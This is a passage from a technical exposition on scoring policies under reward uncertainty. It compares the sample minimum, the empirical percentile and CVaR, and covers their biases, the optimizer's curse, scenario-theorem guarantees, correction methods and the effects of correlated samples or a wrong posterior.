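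Measurements by Schnitzer and colleagues agree with the formula. In the five benchmarks with 300 held-back environments, between 0.2% and 0.5% of environments gave a worse result than the reported minimum, and the formula predicts 0.33%.

This implicit tail level is also very noisy. With N = 100 it averages 1%, but the middle 90% of draws range from 0.05% to 3%, a factor of nearly 60 that doesn't shrink as N grows. By contrast, the share of rewards below the 50th lowest of 1,000 returns averages 5.0%, and the middle 90% of draws range from 3.9% to 6.2%.

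Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, turn N into an explicit setting. With k = 1, their k-of-N measure is a policy's expected minimum over N fresh samples, which is a weighted average of the returns at all percentiles of the posterior. A return at percentile η, where η runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, has weight

N · (1 − η)^(N−1)

With N = 1, all percentiles have equal weight, so the score is the mean return. As N grows, the weight concentrates on the lowest percentiles, until the score depends almost entirely on the worst case.

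Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) use N in this way in *Learning to Be Cautious*. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards on images of handwritten digits. The agent earned 1 for naming the digit correctly, 0 for naming it wrongly and 0.25 for asking for help. At each of 100 training steps, the algorithm drew N of the networks and adjusted the policy to do better under the least favourable one. With N = 20, which they call the most robust setting, the policy asked for help on 2% of new digits. When trained for a single unfamiliar image at a time, it asked on 89% of pictures of clothing. With N = 10, which they call moderate, it asked for help on 1% of the digits. If they had instead taken one minimum over all 2,000 networks, the implicit tail level would have been 0.05%, compared with 4.8% for N = 20.

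### A normally distributed return

Suppose a policy's return has a standard normal distribution over the posterior. The table gives the average score under each rule at ε = 5%. The policy is fixed in advance, so the scores don't include the extra upward bias from choosing a policy on the same samples.

| Samples | Expected share below the minimum | Minimum | Percentile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
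| 10 | 9.1% | −1.54 | −1.54 | −1.54 |
| 20 | 4.8% | −1.87 | −1.87 | −1.87 |
| 100 | 1.0% | −2.51 | −1.69 | −2.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −3.24 | −1.65 | −2.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | −3.85 | −1.65 | −2.06 |
| Limit | 0% | Minus infinity | −1.645 | −2.06 |

From 100 samples on, the percentile and CVaR barely change on average, and their standard deviations shrink to about 0.07 for the percentile and 0.08 for CVaR at N = 1,000, and about 0.02 for both at N = 10,000. The minimum keeps falling, and its standard deviation drops only from about 0.35 to 0.30.

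With ten samples, the minimum is higher than the true 5% quantile. An agent that plans for the worst of ten sampled rewards is therefore less cautious, on average, than one that knows its posterior exactly and ignores the worst 5% of it.

### Other tails

How quickly the minimum falls depends on the shape of the lower tail. The next table compares the normal distribution with three others. The bounded return is uniform between −1 and 0. The exponential return is the negative of an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1. The power-law return falls below −t with probability 1/t², for t ≥ 1.

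| Lower tail | 5% quantile | 5% CVaR | Minimum, N = 100 | Minimum, N = 1,000 | Minimum, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | −0.95 | −0.975 | −0.990 | −0.999 | −0.9999 |
| Normal | −1.645 | −2.06 | −2.51 | −3.24 | −3.85 |
| Exponential | −3.00 | −4.00 | −5.19 | −7.49 | −9.79 |
| Power law | −4.47 | −8.94 | −17.7 | −56.1 | −177 |

When rewards are drawn from a bounded distribution, their minimum approaches a limit, and the gap shrinks like 1/N. For a normal distribution, the minimum falls roughly like −√(2 ln N) and reaches only −4.86 after a million samples. For an exponential distribution, it is close to −(ln N + 0.58), so each tenfold increase in N lowers it by another 2.3. For a power-law distribution, it is close to −√(πN), so each tenfold increase in N multiplies it by 3.2.

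All of these tails can occur with uncertain rewards. A Gaussian prior gives normal tails in states that no demonstration visited. The gamma-distributed costs in Brown and colleagues' maintenance experiment give exponential-type tails. Scaling every weight vector to length 1 makes returns bounded. A heavy-tailed prior, such as Student's t, gives power-law tails.

Sample CVaR converges to a fixed value only if the average return in the tail is finite. If the probability of a return below −t were 1/t instead of 1/t², the true CVaR would be minus infinity, and sample CVaR would fall without limit. The sample percentile would still converge, in this case to −20.

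### The choice of policy changes

Sampling more rewards can change which policy ranks higher under the worst-case rule, because the score falls faster for policies with more uncertain returns. For example, compare the normal policy above with a safe policy that earns −3 under every reward. At N = 100 the normal policy has the higher expected minimum, −2.51 against −3, but at N = 1,000 its expected minimum drops to −3.24, below the safe policy's. The normal policy scores higher under the percentile and CVaR at both sizes and in the limit. Mixing the two policies doesn't help under any of the rules, because a mixture's score is a weighted average of the two policies' scores.

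An agent compares the actual minimum of its own samples with −3. It chooses the normal policy with probability 87% at N = 100, 50% at N = 513, 26% at N = 1,000 and about one in a million at N = 10,000. With 1,000 samples, about a quarter of agents with identical beliefs would therefore disagree with the rest, purely because of their random draws.

The same thing happens whenever rewards are Gaussian. A policy's expected minimum is then its mean return minus 2.51 standard deviations for 100 samples, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. An agent that maximises this score makes the same choices as one that maximises the percentile at tail levels of 0.6%, 0.06% and 0.006% respectively. As N grows, the agent will give up more mean return for the same reduction in standard deviation.

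### When the three rules coincide

At the other extreme, the three rules are identical when εN is at most 1. The tail then holds no more than one sample, so the percentile and CVaR both equal the minimum for every policy. This holds up to N = 20 at ε = 5%, and up to N = 100 at ε = 1%. The 5% CVaR over ten reward models is therefore just the minimum, and comparing the three rules at that level on those models can't show how they differ.

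At ε = 5%, the percentile switches from the lowest return to the second lowest when N goes from 20 to 21, and the expected share of rewards below it jumps from 4.8% to 9.1%. The share falls back to 4.9% by N = 40. With few samples, it makes sense to choose N to be a multiple of 1/ε. Sample CVaR changes gradually because it gives the second-lowest return only fractional weight at first.

The minimum of N samples is the sample CVaR at level 1/N, so an agent that maximises the minimum over 1,000 samples is maximising sample CVaR at 0.1%. For the normal return, the true quantile at that level is −3.09 and the true CVaR is −3.37. The expected minimum, −3.24, lies between them. Drawing more samples under the minimum rule also lowers the tail level, so the tail never holds more than one sample. The accuracy of sample CVaR depends mainly on the number of samples in the tail, so the minimum remains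 noisy even when N is large.

### Sampling towards the true worst case

Someone who wants protection against every possible reward may welcome a falling minimum. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, presents the sampled problem as a stochastic approximation to the problem with all the constraints. On this view, more samples improve the approximation. The normal policy earns less than −3 under some rewards, and a sample of 100 usually misses them.

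This defence works well when there are only a few candidate rewards. Suppose a designer's instruction has ten possible meanings, the least likely of which has a probability of 1%. A set of 299 samples has a 95% chance of including that meaning. Once the samples include all ten, the minimum equals the true worst case, and more sampling doesn't change it. But an agent that can list all ten meanings can plan against them directly, without sampling.

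With a continuous posterior, the minimum can converge only to the lowest level that returns approach with positive probability. If rewards are bounded, the best attainable minimum also converges to its true value. Assif P. K. and colleagues cite a theorem showing this for convex problems, and *Ergodic Approach to Robust Optimization and Infinite Programming Problems* (2019) also proves convergence for non-convex problems.

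Convergence can fail when the set of decisions is unbounded. In an example adapted from Assif P. K. and colleagues, an agent picks any number x and earns 1 if x is at least one unit below a normally distributed θ, and 0 if x is above θ. For any finite sample, the agent can pick a number one unit below the lowest sampled θ and get a minimum of 1, but the true worst case of every choice is 0. A reward-uncertain agent doesn't have this problem, because its occupancies always add up to 1/(1 − γ). If rewards are unbounded, the best attainable minimum falls without limit as more rewards are sampled, unless some policy avoids the unbounded uncertainty, as the safe policy above does.

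Even where convergence is certain, it can be far too slow. Assif P. K. and colleagues test a problem in which the uncertain quantity is a point in a cube whose coordinates range from −1 to 1, and the worst case is at the centre. In 20 dimensions, only about one point in a million has all its coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5. After a million samples, the error is still 0.25, on a cost that ranges from −1 to 1. In 50 dimensions, the error is about 0.5.

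The sampled minimum can also stay far above the true worst return when the uncertainty is over reward weights. Suppose the weight vector has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction, and a policy's vector of feature counts also has length 1. The true worst return is −1, which occurs when the two vectors point in opposite directions. With three features, the return is uniform between −1 and 1, and the minimum over 1,000 samples averages −0.998. With 50 features, the minimum averages about −0.44 over 1,000 samples and about −0.62 over a million.

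A limit on the share of rewards below y, like the one from the scenario theorem, therefore doesn't show how close y is to the true worst case. Bounding that gap also requires knowing how much probability lies near the worst case. *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (Wang, 2022) uses sensitivity analysis to derive such bounds for convex problems from a finite number of samples.

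The true worst case also doesn't depend on the demonstrations. Demonstrations never rule out a reward, so they change only how soon an extreme one is sampled. With enough samples, two agents with the same prior would reach the same worst-case value for each policy, even if they had watched entirely different demonstrations. Chen and Bowling call worst-case analysis of a known distribution "non-sensical" unless the distribution is bounded, in which case they say it offers nothing over a plain set of possible values. For example, if the reward weights can be any vector of length 1, a policy's worst return is minus the length of its feature-count vector, which an agent can compute without sampling.

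### Fixing the number of samples in advance

A designer can stop the growth in caution by choosing ε and δ first and drawing only the number of samples they require. For ε = δ = 5%, a policy fixed in advance requires 59 samples, and one that the agent optimises over three reward features requires 153 by the scenario theorem. Zieglmeier and colleagues use a closed-form bound in this way to set the number of scenarios for a predictive controller. Setting the sample size this way is an improvement because the designer chooses the tail level explicitly, and two designers who make the same choice will draw the same number of samples.

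The resulting minimum is still more conservative than the designer asked for. With N = 59, the expected share of rewards below the minimum is 1.7%, not 5%. The sample has to be large enough to keep the share under 5% even in an unlucky draw, so in a typical draw the share is far lower. Luedtke and Ahmed complain that users of such methods generally can't tell how conservative the solutions are. They can guarantee only with probability (1 − ε)^N that the best sampled minimum is at least as high as the best true ε-quantile. At ε = 5%, the guaranteed probability is 5% for N = 59 and 0.04% for N = 153.

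Fixing N also prevents the agent from using more samples to reduce the noise. For the standard normal return, the lowest of 59 samples averages −2.31 with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The 39th lowest of 1,000 samples gives the same guarantee, that at most 5% of rewards fall below it with 95% confidence, but it averages −1.77 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. It is a better choice when the agent can draw 1,000 samples, because it is less noisy and much closer to the true quantile of −1.645.

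When the agent optimises the policy, the required N also depends on the size of the problem. Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, notes that the standard bounds for convex problems are of order d/N, where d is the number of variables, so doubling d requires about twice as many samples for the same guarantee. He avoids an explicit dependence on d by requiring the solution to satisfy each sampled constraint with a margin, but the agent gives up some return to do so.

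Chen and Bowling's measure keeps N fixed but still benefits from more computation. The agent draws a new batch of N rewards at every step, so more batches bring the policy closer to solving the same problem. With N = 20, the score of the standard normal return converges to −1.87 as the number of batches grows. The objective is still a minimum over a batch, but like CVaR, it has a fixed target.

When the agent uses the k worst of N sampled rewards, the batch size N matters even if k/N stays the same. Chen and Bowling compared 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 in a simulation of insulin treatment with uncertain rewards and transition probabilities, and evaluated the policies on more than 10,000 sampled models. Both settings target the worst 20% of models, but 1-of-5 puts a third of its weight outside that tail, compared with only about 11% for 10-of-50. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better in the worst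 20% of models and gave up more performance in the better ones. As N grows with k/N held fixed, the weight outside the tail disappears and the measure becomes CVaR.

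## How far a chosen policy's score overstates its robustness

A policy's lowest return over 100 sampled rewards can't be below its worst possible return, but it is usually below the 5% quantile of its returns. It therefore tends to overestimate the worst case and underestimate the quantile, so a claim that the score is biased needs to specify which quantity it is meant to estimate. The bias also grows when the agent chooses and scores the policy using the same samples.

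### Expected scores for a uniform return

Suppose a policy's return is uniform between 0 and 1 over the posterior, so that for any y between 0 and 1, a share y of reward functions give it a return below y. Its worst possible return is 0, its 5% quantile is 0.05, and its 5% CVaR is 0.025, the mean of the returns below that quantile.

To find the expected scores with N samples, place N + 1 points at random on a circle of circumference 1 and cut the circle at one of them. The other N points are then independent and uniform on a line of length 1. The N + 1 gaps between neighbours all have the same distribution and add up to 1, so each averages 1/(N + 1). The k-th lowest return lies k gaps from the start, which gives

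E[x_k] = k / (N + 1)

With N = 100 and ε = 5%, the minimum averages 1/101 and the percentile averages 5/101. Sample CVaR is the mean of the five lowest returns, so it averages (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/(5 · 101), or 3/101.

| Score | Expected value | True quantity | True value | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.0099 | Worst case | 0 | +0.0099 |
| Minimum | 0.0099 | 5% quantile | 0.05 | −0.0401 |
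| Percentile | 0.0495 | 5% quantile | 0.05 | −0.0005 |
| CVaR | 0.0297 | 5% CVaR | 0.025 | +0.0047 |

The CVaR bias is nearly a fifth of the true value, but random error matters more in any one draw, with a standard deviation of 0.014 for sample CVaR and 0.021 for the percentile. For a uniform return, the CVaR bias equals (1 − ε)/(2(N + 1)) when εN is a whole number, so 1,000 samples reduce it to 0.0005.

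### Why sample CVaR is optimistic

Sample CVaR is too high on average, or at best exactly right, whatever the distribution of returns. Van Beesten, Koning and Morton (2024), in *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs*, prove the equivalent result for losses, where the sampled risk is too low. For returns, the proof uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's function F(σ), with F_N(σ) for its version over N samples. For any threshold σ chosen without looking at the samples, the average of F_N(σ) over random draws is the true F(σ). Sample CVaR is the maximum of F_N over σ, so it is at least as high as F_N(q), where q is the true ε-quantile. Averaging over draws gives

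E[sample CVaR] ≥ E[F_N(q)] = F(q) = true CVaR

The inequality arises because the maximisation fits σ to the samples drawn. In the uniform example, F_N(0.05) averages exactly 0.025, and letting σ vary with the samples adds the other 0.0047.

The proof requires only that F_N(σ) has the right average for each fixed σ, so the samples don't have to be independent. Samples from a Markov chain meet this condition if each has the posterior distribution, although their correlation may make the bias larger.

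The proof also covers other risk measures that take the best value of an average over some adjustable quantity. But van Beesten and colleagues note that the direction of the bias is no longer clear if the measure then takes a worst case over several weightings of the tail, because fitting the weightings to the samples pushes the score the other way. A related problem affects agents that fit a distribution to the samples and compute risk from it. Pitera and Schmidt (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of risk*, show that plugging estimated parameters into a risk formula systematically underestimates risk. They define bias by an economic criterion instead of the usual statistical one, and derive closed-form corrections for normal distributions.

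### Why the percentile can err either way

The percentile is a single ranked return, not a maximum, so the same argument doesn't apply. Its bias depends on rounding and on the shape of the distribution near the cut-off.

In the uniform example, the fifth-lowest return averages 5/101, or about 0.0495, which is slightly below the true 5th percentile of 0.05. The other convention uses the sixth-lowest return, which averages about 0.0594 and so overstates the percentile.

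The shape of the return distribution affects the expected percentile. Each return can be written as Q(U), where U is uniform and Q(p) is the true p-quantile of the return. The expected percentile is the average of Q over the random position of the fifth-lowest U. If Q curves upwards near ε, high draws of this U raise the return by more than low draws reduce it, which pushes the average up; downward curvature pushes it down. For example, if the return is the square of a uniform variable, so that returns are concentrated near zero, the fifth lowest of 100 averages 0.0029, while the true quantile is 0.0025. For a normal return, whose lower tail thins out, the fifth lowest of 100 averages slightly below the true quantile.

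These biases are small, but they can affect an algorithm that uses the empirical quantile at every step. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* trains policies with an estimated gradient of CVaR, and the quantile's bias makes this estimate biased too. It proves that the estimate's bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so one can choose sample sizes that ensure the training converges.

### The optimizer's curse

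Now suppose the agent has ten policies whose returns are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so no policy is better than another under any of the rules. The agent scores all ten on the same 100 sampled rewards and chooses the one with the highest score.

A single policy's minimum exceeds y with probability (1 − y)^100. The highest of the ten minima is below y only if all ten are, so its expected value is

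∫ ( 1 − [ 1 − (1 − y)^100 ]^10 ) dy, from 0 to 1

which is 0.0288. On average, about 2.9% of rewards therefore fall below the winning minimum, compared with 1% for a policy fixed in advance. The same calculation for the other rules gives the following averages.

| Rule used to choose and score | True value of every policy | Score of one fixed policy | Score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
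| Percentile | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| CVaR | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.055 |

The percentile was almost unbiased for a fixed policy, but the winner's percentile is well above the true quantile. The winner's CVaR is more than twice its true CVaR. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, explain it with Jensen's inequality: the average of a maximum is at least as high as the maximum of the averages. For CVaR, this gives

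E[in-sample CVaR of the chosen policy] ≥ CVaR of the best policy ≥ CVaR of the chosen policy

The left inequality holds because the chosen policy scores at least as well on the samples as the truly best policy, and the best policy's score is optimistic on average. The corresponding inequality for the percentile usually holds but isn't guaranteed, because a fixed policy's percentile can be pessimistic. For example, with one candidate, the uniform percentile is slightly too low.

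Choosing the policy with the best score also weakens high-confidence claims. For a fixed policy, the probability that more than 5% of rewards lie below the minimum of 100 samples is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. For the best-scoring of ten policies, it is 5.8%. The sampled percentile exceeds the true quantile in 44% of draws for a fixed policy and in 99.7% for the best-scoring one. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) distinguishes a guarantee that holds for each decision separately from one that holds for all decisions at once. Because the chosen policy depends on the samples, only the second kind of guarantee is certain to cover it.

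The size of the curse depends on how close the candidates are. For K candidates whose true scores and sampling errors are both normally distributed, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

(1 − h²) · σ_w · κ_K

Here σ_w is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from differences in true scores, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables, about 1.54 for K = 10. If all ten candidates are equally good, the overstatement is 1.54 standard errors. If the standard deviation of their true scores is three times the standard error, the overstatement is about half a standard error, because the candidate with the highest measured score is usually one of the best.

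Correlation between policies also reduces the curse. If all ten policies earned the same return under every reward, they would effectively be one policy, and the expected share of rewards under which it earns less than its minimum would fall back to 1%. An agent choosing from a continuum of policies has infinitely many candidates, but nearby ones have nearly the same returns. By the scenario theorem, a policy optimised over three reward features earns less than its minimum under at most 4/101, or about 4%, of rewards on average.

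More samples reduce the overstatement, but slowly when candidates are tied. With 1,000 sampled rewards, the winner of ten averages about 0.061 on the percentile and 0.032 on CVaR. Dentcheva and Lin (2021), in *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization*, note that the bias of the best sampled average never increases with the sample size N. It shrinks faster than 1/√N if there is a single best decision, but only at that rate if there are several. In their experiments, they still found significant biases at large sample sizes.

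An agent can choose well even when the chosen policy's score is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to correct the results of randomised experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimate from regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. Choosing any of the ten uniform policies causes no regret, since they are equally good, but a designer who relied on the winning score would greatly overestimate the system's robustness.

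### Two choices fitted to the same samples

The CVaR program optimises the policy and the threshold σ together. Van Beesten and colleagues write this as the maximisation of an ordinary average, so σ is another decision variable that can overfit. The overstatement is 0.0047 when the policy is fixed and only σ is free, and rises to 0.030 when there are ten policies to choose from.

Overfitting σ also makes it harder for a designer to estimate how far a candidate policy is from the best one. The standard method subtracts the candidate's score on the samples from the highest score any policy attains on them. For mean returns, this difference overstates the gap on average, because the highest score is biased upward and the candidate's score is unbiased. For CVaR, the candidate's score is also biased upward, so the difference can understate the gap.

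For example, suppose the candidate has the uniform return and a safe alternative earns 0.10 under every reward. The true gap in CVaR is 0.075. With 100 samples, the best score is almost always 0.10 and the candidate's score averages 0.0297, so the estimated gap averages only about 0.070. A confidence interval built around this estimate starts from a value that is too low.

### Testing on fresh rewards

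The simplest fix is to score the chosen policy on the held-back list of rewards described earlier. In the example with ten policies, the winner's average scores on 100 fresh rewards are again 0.0099, 0.0495 and 0.0297, whichever rule chose it. Fresh rewards remove the optimizer's curse but not the bias that even a fixed policy's score has.

For the minimum and the percentile, the designer can account for that remaining bias by reporting a suitably low-ranked return, as in the earlier rank bounds. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) bounds a quantile similarly, by treating the bound as the decision variable in a scenario program.

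Fresh rewards are easy to use but may be hard to obtain. If the number of samples is fixed, holding some back leaves fewer for choosing a good policy. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate CVaR. It draws more rewards from the region where the policy does badly, then weights them to correct for the oversampling. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* recommends it for small tail levels.

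If the designer also uses the fresh list to choose the best of ten trained policies, the chosen policy's score will again be too high on average. Even with one candidate, an acceptance test biases the scores of policies that pass. Suppose a policy's true score is one standard error below the required level, and the measured score is unbiased with a normal error. The policy passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, its score is too high by about 1.53 standard errors on average, according to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. A designer who wants to report an unbiased score after the test needs another fresh list.

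### The two-sample estimator

An ordinary CVaR estimate on fresh rewards is still optimistic, because it fits σ to those rewards. Van Beesten and colleagues avoid this with two independent lists:

1. Fix the policy, sample m rewards, and record the policy's empirical percentile σ_m.
2. Sample n more rewards and calculate F_n(σ_m), using the recorded threshold.

Since σ_m doesn't depend on the second list, the average of F_n(σ_m) over random draws of that list is the true F(σ_m). This is at most the true CVaR, because CVaR is the maximum of F. So on average the estimate is either pessimistic or exactly right.

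For the uniform return, the loss from using the wrong threshold has a simple form:

CVaR − F(σ) = (σ − ε)² / (2ε)

With m = 100, this averages 0.0046, so the two-sample estimate averages 0.0204. The ordinary estimate on 100 rewards was too high by about the same amount. But the designer can make m large, since finding a threshold requires only one ranked return from the list. With m = 10,000, the two-sample estimate averages 0.02495, practically the true value.

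The σ from the original optimisation would also give a pessimistic estimate on a fresh list, without step 1. Van Beesten and colleagues advise against using it, because the optimisation can typically use far fewer samples than the simpler search for σ alone. A threshold of 0.087, for instance, which was the winner's average percentile in the earlier example, would reduce the expected score from 0.025 to 0.011.

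Once σ_m is fixed, the estimate is an ordinary average of n terms, so the usual methods for means apply. With n = 10,000 and a threshold close to 0.05, the standard error in the uniform example is about 0.0013, and an approximate 95% lower confidence limit would typically be 0.023. An exact guarantee still needs a limit on extreme returns, as the concentration bounds for CVaR do.

Using the two-sample estimate for the candidate also corrects the estimated gap between the candidate and the best policy. In the example with the safe alternative, the average estimated gap becomes 0.080 with m = 100, above the true 0.075. To get an upper confidence limit, the designer can repeat the calculation on several independent lists and use Student's t distribution. Each repetition requires a full policy optimisation, which takes much more computation than scoring one policy. Van Beesten and colleagues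 say their method isn't intended for problems where generating many samples is resource-intensive or impossible.

### Corrections that reuse the samples

If the agent can't draw enough fresh rewards, it can try to estimate the bias from the samples it has. K-fold cross-validation divides these N samples into K batches. The agent chooses a policy K times, each time leaving out one batch and scoring the policy on that batch. Leave-one-out cross-validation does the same with one sample per batch, so it requires N optimisations. Iyengar and colleagues point out that K-fold scores tend to underestimate mean performance when K is small, because each policy comes from fewer samples than the final one.

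Small batches also make CVaR estimates too optimistic. If 100 samples are divided into five batches of 20, the 5% CVaR of each batch is just its minimum. For a return uniform on [0, 1], this minimum averages 1/21, or 0.048, nearly twice the true CVaR. Leaving out one sample at a time makes the bias worse, since the CVaR of a single return is that return. A better version would take σ from outside the batch, as the two-sample estimator does.

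In *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) found that this kind of validation error can affect the final decision. They studied insurance contracts using entropic risk, which gives exponentially more weight to larger losses. When they used cross-validation to choose how cautious the insurer should be, risk on new data was significantly higher if they didn't correct the validation scores.

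Sadana and colleagues correct the bias with a bootstrap. They fit a distribution to the data, with a component for the tail, and repeatedly draw artificial samples from it. They then calculate the score on each sample and measure how far the scores are from the fitted distribution's known value. Resampling the original data doesn't work well enough, because the data often contain no extreme cases. Their method takes more computation, and the accuracy of the correction depends on how well the tail is fitted.

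A similar method for CVaR fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the returns beyond some threshold. A threshold too far into the tail leaves few samples and makes the estimate noisy, while one too close to the centre makes the model fit badly and biases the estimate. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, 2021) derives a correction for this bias, which allows a less extreme threshold and therefore uses more of the data. The correction only addresses tail estimation, so it doesn't remove the effect of choosing among policies.

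Iyengar and colleagues' Optimizer's Information Criterion does target that effect. It uses the decision's sensitivity to each sample to calculate the leading part of the bias, and needs only one optimisation. In a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 samples, the ordinary in-sample average underestimated the cost and five-fold cross-validation overestimated it. The criterion's estimate was close enough to the true cost to identify the best degree of caution. Leave-one-out cross-validation performed similarly but took far more computation.

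The criterion is difficult to use with a policy trained by a complicated algorithm, because it requires derivatives of the objective and knowledge of how the optimiser responds to the data. With CVaR, the shortfall also has a kink at σ, so its second derivative with respect to σ depends on the density of returns there, which is hard to estimate from a few tail samples. The minimum and the percentile aren't averages over samples, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

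Dentcheva and Lin instead change the optimisation problem by replacing each sample with a narrow symmetric distribution centred on it. The shortfall is a convex function of the sampled reward weights, so averaging it over this distribution can only increase it, which lowers every policy's CVaR score. They show that a narrow enough distribution reduces the bias under their conditions. One that is too wide makes the score pessimistic, and how to choose the best width remains an open question. This method needs one optimisation, whereas the jackknife, an older correction that leaves out each sample in turn, needs N + 1.

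Another approach makes the agent less likely to choose a policy because of a lucky score. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2011), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, penalise portfolios whose estimated mean and CVaR are highly variable. An equivalent penalty on policies would favour those whose scores vary little from one sample of reward functions to another. It would lower the chosen policy's in-sample score somewhat, and that policy would still need a separate evaluation.

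One could also subtract a safety margin from every score. Liu and colleagues object that margins based on general bounds can be much larger than necessary and depend on a measure of complexity that may be hard to calculate. They instead optimise against the worst distribution within a certain distance of the sampled one. For expected costs, their method gives a uniform guarantee whose failure probability falls exponentially with N. The resulting scores are nearly the most favourable possible for that rate of decline. However, the optimisation problem is more complicated, and the guarantee applies in the limit of many samples.

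### Guarantees and costs compared

The scenario theorem and its sampling-and-discarding version cover a minimum or a percentile that the agent optimises on the same samples. For CVaR, Ramponi and Campi (2018), in *Expected shortfall*, certify the threshold where the sampled tail begins. This limits only the share of reward functions under which the policy scores below the threshold, so it doesn't certify the CVaR itself. Arici, Campi and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of the Risk for Empirical CVaR*, study the trade-off between flexible decisions and reliable generalisation under very general assumptions.

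The linear programs for the minimum and CVaR grow with every sample, and according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the number of constraints can be an obstacle in large problems. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for scenario problems, uses the CVaR program for a pension fund that divides its money among eight assets. This program has nine main decision variables, including the threshold, plus the shortfall variables. In the table, d is the number of decision variables in the scenario theorem.

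| Rule | Target | Bias for a fixed policy | Guarantee after optimising on the same samples | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample minimum | Worst possible return | Optimistic; usually pessimistic as an estimate of the ε-quantile when N is well above 1/ε | For convex problems, expected share of rewards below the score is at most d/(N + 1) | One linear program with N return constraints |
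| Empirical percentile | ε-quantile | Either sign, depending on rounding and the shape of the tail | For convex problems, a limit on the share of rewards below the score, if the agent discards fewer samples than the plain percentile allows | Mixed-integer program; NP-hard in general |
| Sample CVaR | Mean return over the worst fraction ε of rewards | Optimistic or zero | A bound on true CVaR if returns are bounded; threshold certificates limit only the share of rewards below σ | One linear program with N shortfall variables |

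## When the sampled rewards misrepresent the real uncertainty

Every guarantee so far applies to a new reward drawn from the distribution that the agent sampled, but the designer wants to know about the true reward. The samples can mislead in three ways: the sampler may keep returning the same few rewards, the prior or the model of the human may be wrong, or the distribution may leave out the true reward. More sampling helps only with the first problem, because it doesn't change the distribution.

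### Repeated rewards from a Markov chain

A Markov chain often stays put for many steps. Take a simple chain that draws a fresh reward from the posterior with probability 10% at each step and otherwise repeats its last one. Each entry has the posterior distribution, but 2,000 entries contain only about 200 different rewards. For estimating an average, they are worth even less. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise average:

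N_eff = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

where ρ_t is the correlation between entries t steps apart. Here ρ_t is 0.9^t, so the denominator is 19 and the 2,000 entries are worth 105 independent draws.

Repeats don't change the minimum, so only the number of different rewards in the list matters. On average, 0.5% of rewards fall below the minimum of these 2,000 entries, instead of 0.05%. The guarantee for a policy fixed in advance weakens more. With 59 entries from this chain, there is a 71% chance (0.95 · 0.995⁵⁸) that more than 5% of rewards lie below the minimum, instead of a 5% chance. The agent would need 589 entries to restore the guarantee.

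The percentile rule becomes less reliable because low returns in this chain come in long runs or not at all. The 39th lowest of 1,000 returns is above the true 5% quantile about 40% of the time, compared with 4% for independent samples. Sample CVaR also becomes more optimistic. For a return uniform between 0 and 1, the sample CVaR of 1,000 entries from the chain overstates the true 5% CVaR of 0.025 by about 0.01 on average, compared with 0.0005 for independent samples.

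Keeping every fifth entry, as Brown and colleagues did, saves time evaluating policies on near-duplicates but adds no information. If this chain runs for 10,000 steps, its entries are equivalent to 526 independent draws, and the 2,000 kept after thinning are equivalent to 515. Getting more information requires a longer chain or one with less correlated entries. A designer should also calculate the effective sample size for the event that matters, such as a return below the reported level, because a chain can estimate the average precisely while rarely sampling the tail.

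Sometimes a longer chain is impractical. Suppose 10% of the posterior lies in a separate region where the policy does badly, and the chain needs a million steps on average to reach it. A run of 10,000 steps that starts elsewhere will miss the region 99% of the time. All three scores will then look good and stable, although the true 5% quantile lies inside the missed region. Starting several chains from different random rewards takes little compute and can reveal the problem.

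### A wrong prior or a wrong model of the human

Suppose the sampler works perfectly but draws from the wrong posterior. For example, a policy's return might be standard normal under the sampled distribution, when a correct analysis of the same evidence would give it a standard deviation of 2.

| Rule | Typical score | Share of rewards below it, sampled distribution | Share below it, correct distribution |
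|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, N = 100 | −2.51 | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| Minimum, N = 10,000 | −3.85 | 0.006% | 2.7% |
| Percentile, ε = 5% | −1.645 | 5% | 20.5% |
| CVaR, ε = 5% | −2.06 | 2.0% | 15.1% |

As the agent samples more rewards, the percentile converges to a level that a fifth of the correct distribution falls below, and CVaR converges to −2.06 instead of the correct −4.13. The sampled minimum keeps falling, so extra samples make up for some of the error under the worst-case rule. But the amount of extra caution does not depend on how wrong the posterior is.

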